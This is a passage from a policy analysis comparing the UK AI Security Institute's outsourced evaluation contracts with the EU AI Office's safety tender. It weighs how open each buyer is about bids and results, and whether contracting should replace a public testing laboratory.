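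AISI still buys in outside help. The institute belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose notices record the following contracts:

| Supplier | Task | Value | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million | 18 bids |
| Mila | International AI Safety Report, 2025/26 | £720,000 | Direct award |
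| Mila | International AI Safety Report, first edition | £200,000 | Direct award |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's methods for assessing risk | £63,543 | Direct award |

The first contract is the closest match to the EU tender. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 13 of the 18 bids came from small or medium-sized organisations. The contract is worth about €5.8 million, which is nearly two-thirds of the budget for all six EU lots and twice the department's initial estimate of £2.5 million. The notice gives no reason for the increase.

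DSIT bought this work under the procurement code for research services, while the Commission classed its tender as evaluation consultancy. These classifications fit the buyers' different aims, though they don't determine what a contractor does. DSIT wanted evaluations as well as research to understand the risks and develop ways to reduce them. Quality counted for 70% of its decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%, so a weak team could not easily win on a low price.

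The department also published the winner, the price and the number of bids two days after signing. The same facts about the EU's contracts are still missing, and the number of bids would be especially useful. If 18 teams had competed for each lot, the Commission could choose a different contractor next time. If FAR.AI's was the only bid for lot 1, the Commission would find it much harder to replace that team.

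The UK's other contracts were less competitive. DSIT went directly to SaferAI for the review of AISI's methods, and its *Justification* (2025) cites "absence of competition for technical reasons". There may well be few organisations able to do such a review, but a buyer cannot be sure of that without asking others. It is still a good sign that the institute paid an outsider to examine its methods. The AI Office could also have an outsider review its contractors' tests, ideally someone with no role in the lots.

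Mila is a research institute in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) records the first award, and DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records the second. Both awards are service contracts, but they pay for a public report. If the Commission's own contractors publish nothing, the type of contract is not the reason, because a buyer can include publication in the work it pays for.

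AISI publishes many of its own test results too, and a regulator can do this without giving away the test itself.

If the AI Office tested whether a model could break into a simulated company network, it could publish the success rate and the test conditions, such as whether the model's safeguards were on and whether anyone was defending the network. Readers could then judge how far the result applies to a real company without the Office having to release the simulated network. The Office might have to delay publication if the result was evidence in an open case.

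Unlike the Office, AISI cannot fine a company for refusing access or order it to withdraw a model, so it depends on cooperation. This probably makes some companies more open with it, because what they reveal is less likely to lead to a penalty. But companies can also refuse AISI access, whereas the Office can require it, at least for models on the EU market. AISI also has a reason to avoid upsetting the developers it tests.

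This limits how far the EU could copy the British approach. If the people who publish research on a model also helped build a case against its provider, the provider could argue that they had made up their minds in advance. A public laboratory would probably need some independence from the investigators, as the JRC has from the AI Office.

### A first market, or a substitute for a public laboratory?

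The safety contracts may be the start of a European market for independent evaluation. Today, many evaluators depend on AI companies for access and often for income. A public customer gives them another source of money and a reason to develop tests that the companies would not ask for. It also gives them the reference project they will need to win the next contract. In a few years, the Office could have several teams competing for each subject, and companies that need external evaluators under the Code could hire the same teams.

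The UK's 18 bids suggest that such a market is possible, at least for cyber and autonomous capabilities, though not all 18 teams may have been able to do the work well. A contract on biological weapons might also attract fewer bids, because far fewer people have the necessary expertise.

The EU tender may also be too small to have much effect. There is so little money for each organisation that most small ones will still need other customers, most obviously AI companies. Confidentiality makes those customers harder to find, because a new evaluator cannot show them what it did for the Commission.

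The opposite view is that the contracts let the EU avoid building a public laboratory that it needs. Such a laboratory could keep its researchers between projects, maintain the same tests for many years and follow up unexpected results without renegotiating a contract. If a test turned out to be too easy, the people who made it would have to fix it. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, whose open letter appeared in November, come close to this view in calling for the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims.

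Supporters of outsourcing can reply that a laboratory takes years to set up, and the Office needed tests by August 2026. The Commission's pay and hiring rules would also make it hard to recruit the best people, and specialists in subjects such as radiological weapons might have little to do for much of the year. The British institute combines both approaches, since it has 100 technical staff but still pays others to run evaluations.

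The disagreement is therefore mostly about proportions. The European Commission (2026) plans to hire about 40 people for enforcement in 2027. At an assumed €100,000 each, they would cost €4 million a year, a third more than the safety tender. So the Commission is already investing in its own staff as well as in contractors. But the call was mainly for the compliance and safety units, and investigations will compete with research for the new technologists' time. A laboratory would need some staff who can continue their research when a case becomes urgent.

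Contracts make the most sense for rare or highly specialised work, such as laboratory studies of novices. Tests that the Office will repeat on every new model are better suited to a public team, whose staff would improve with each repetition. The Office could use the current contracts to train its own staff to take over those tests. The outside team would run the first round, both teams would run the second together, and the Office would run the third. The contractors would lose some future business, so the Office should write this handover into the agreement and pay for the extra time.
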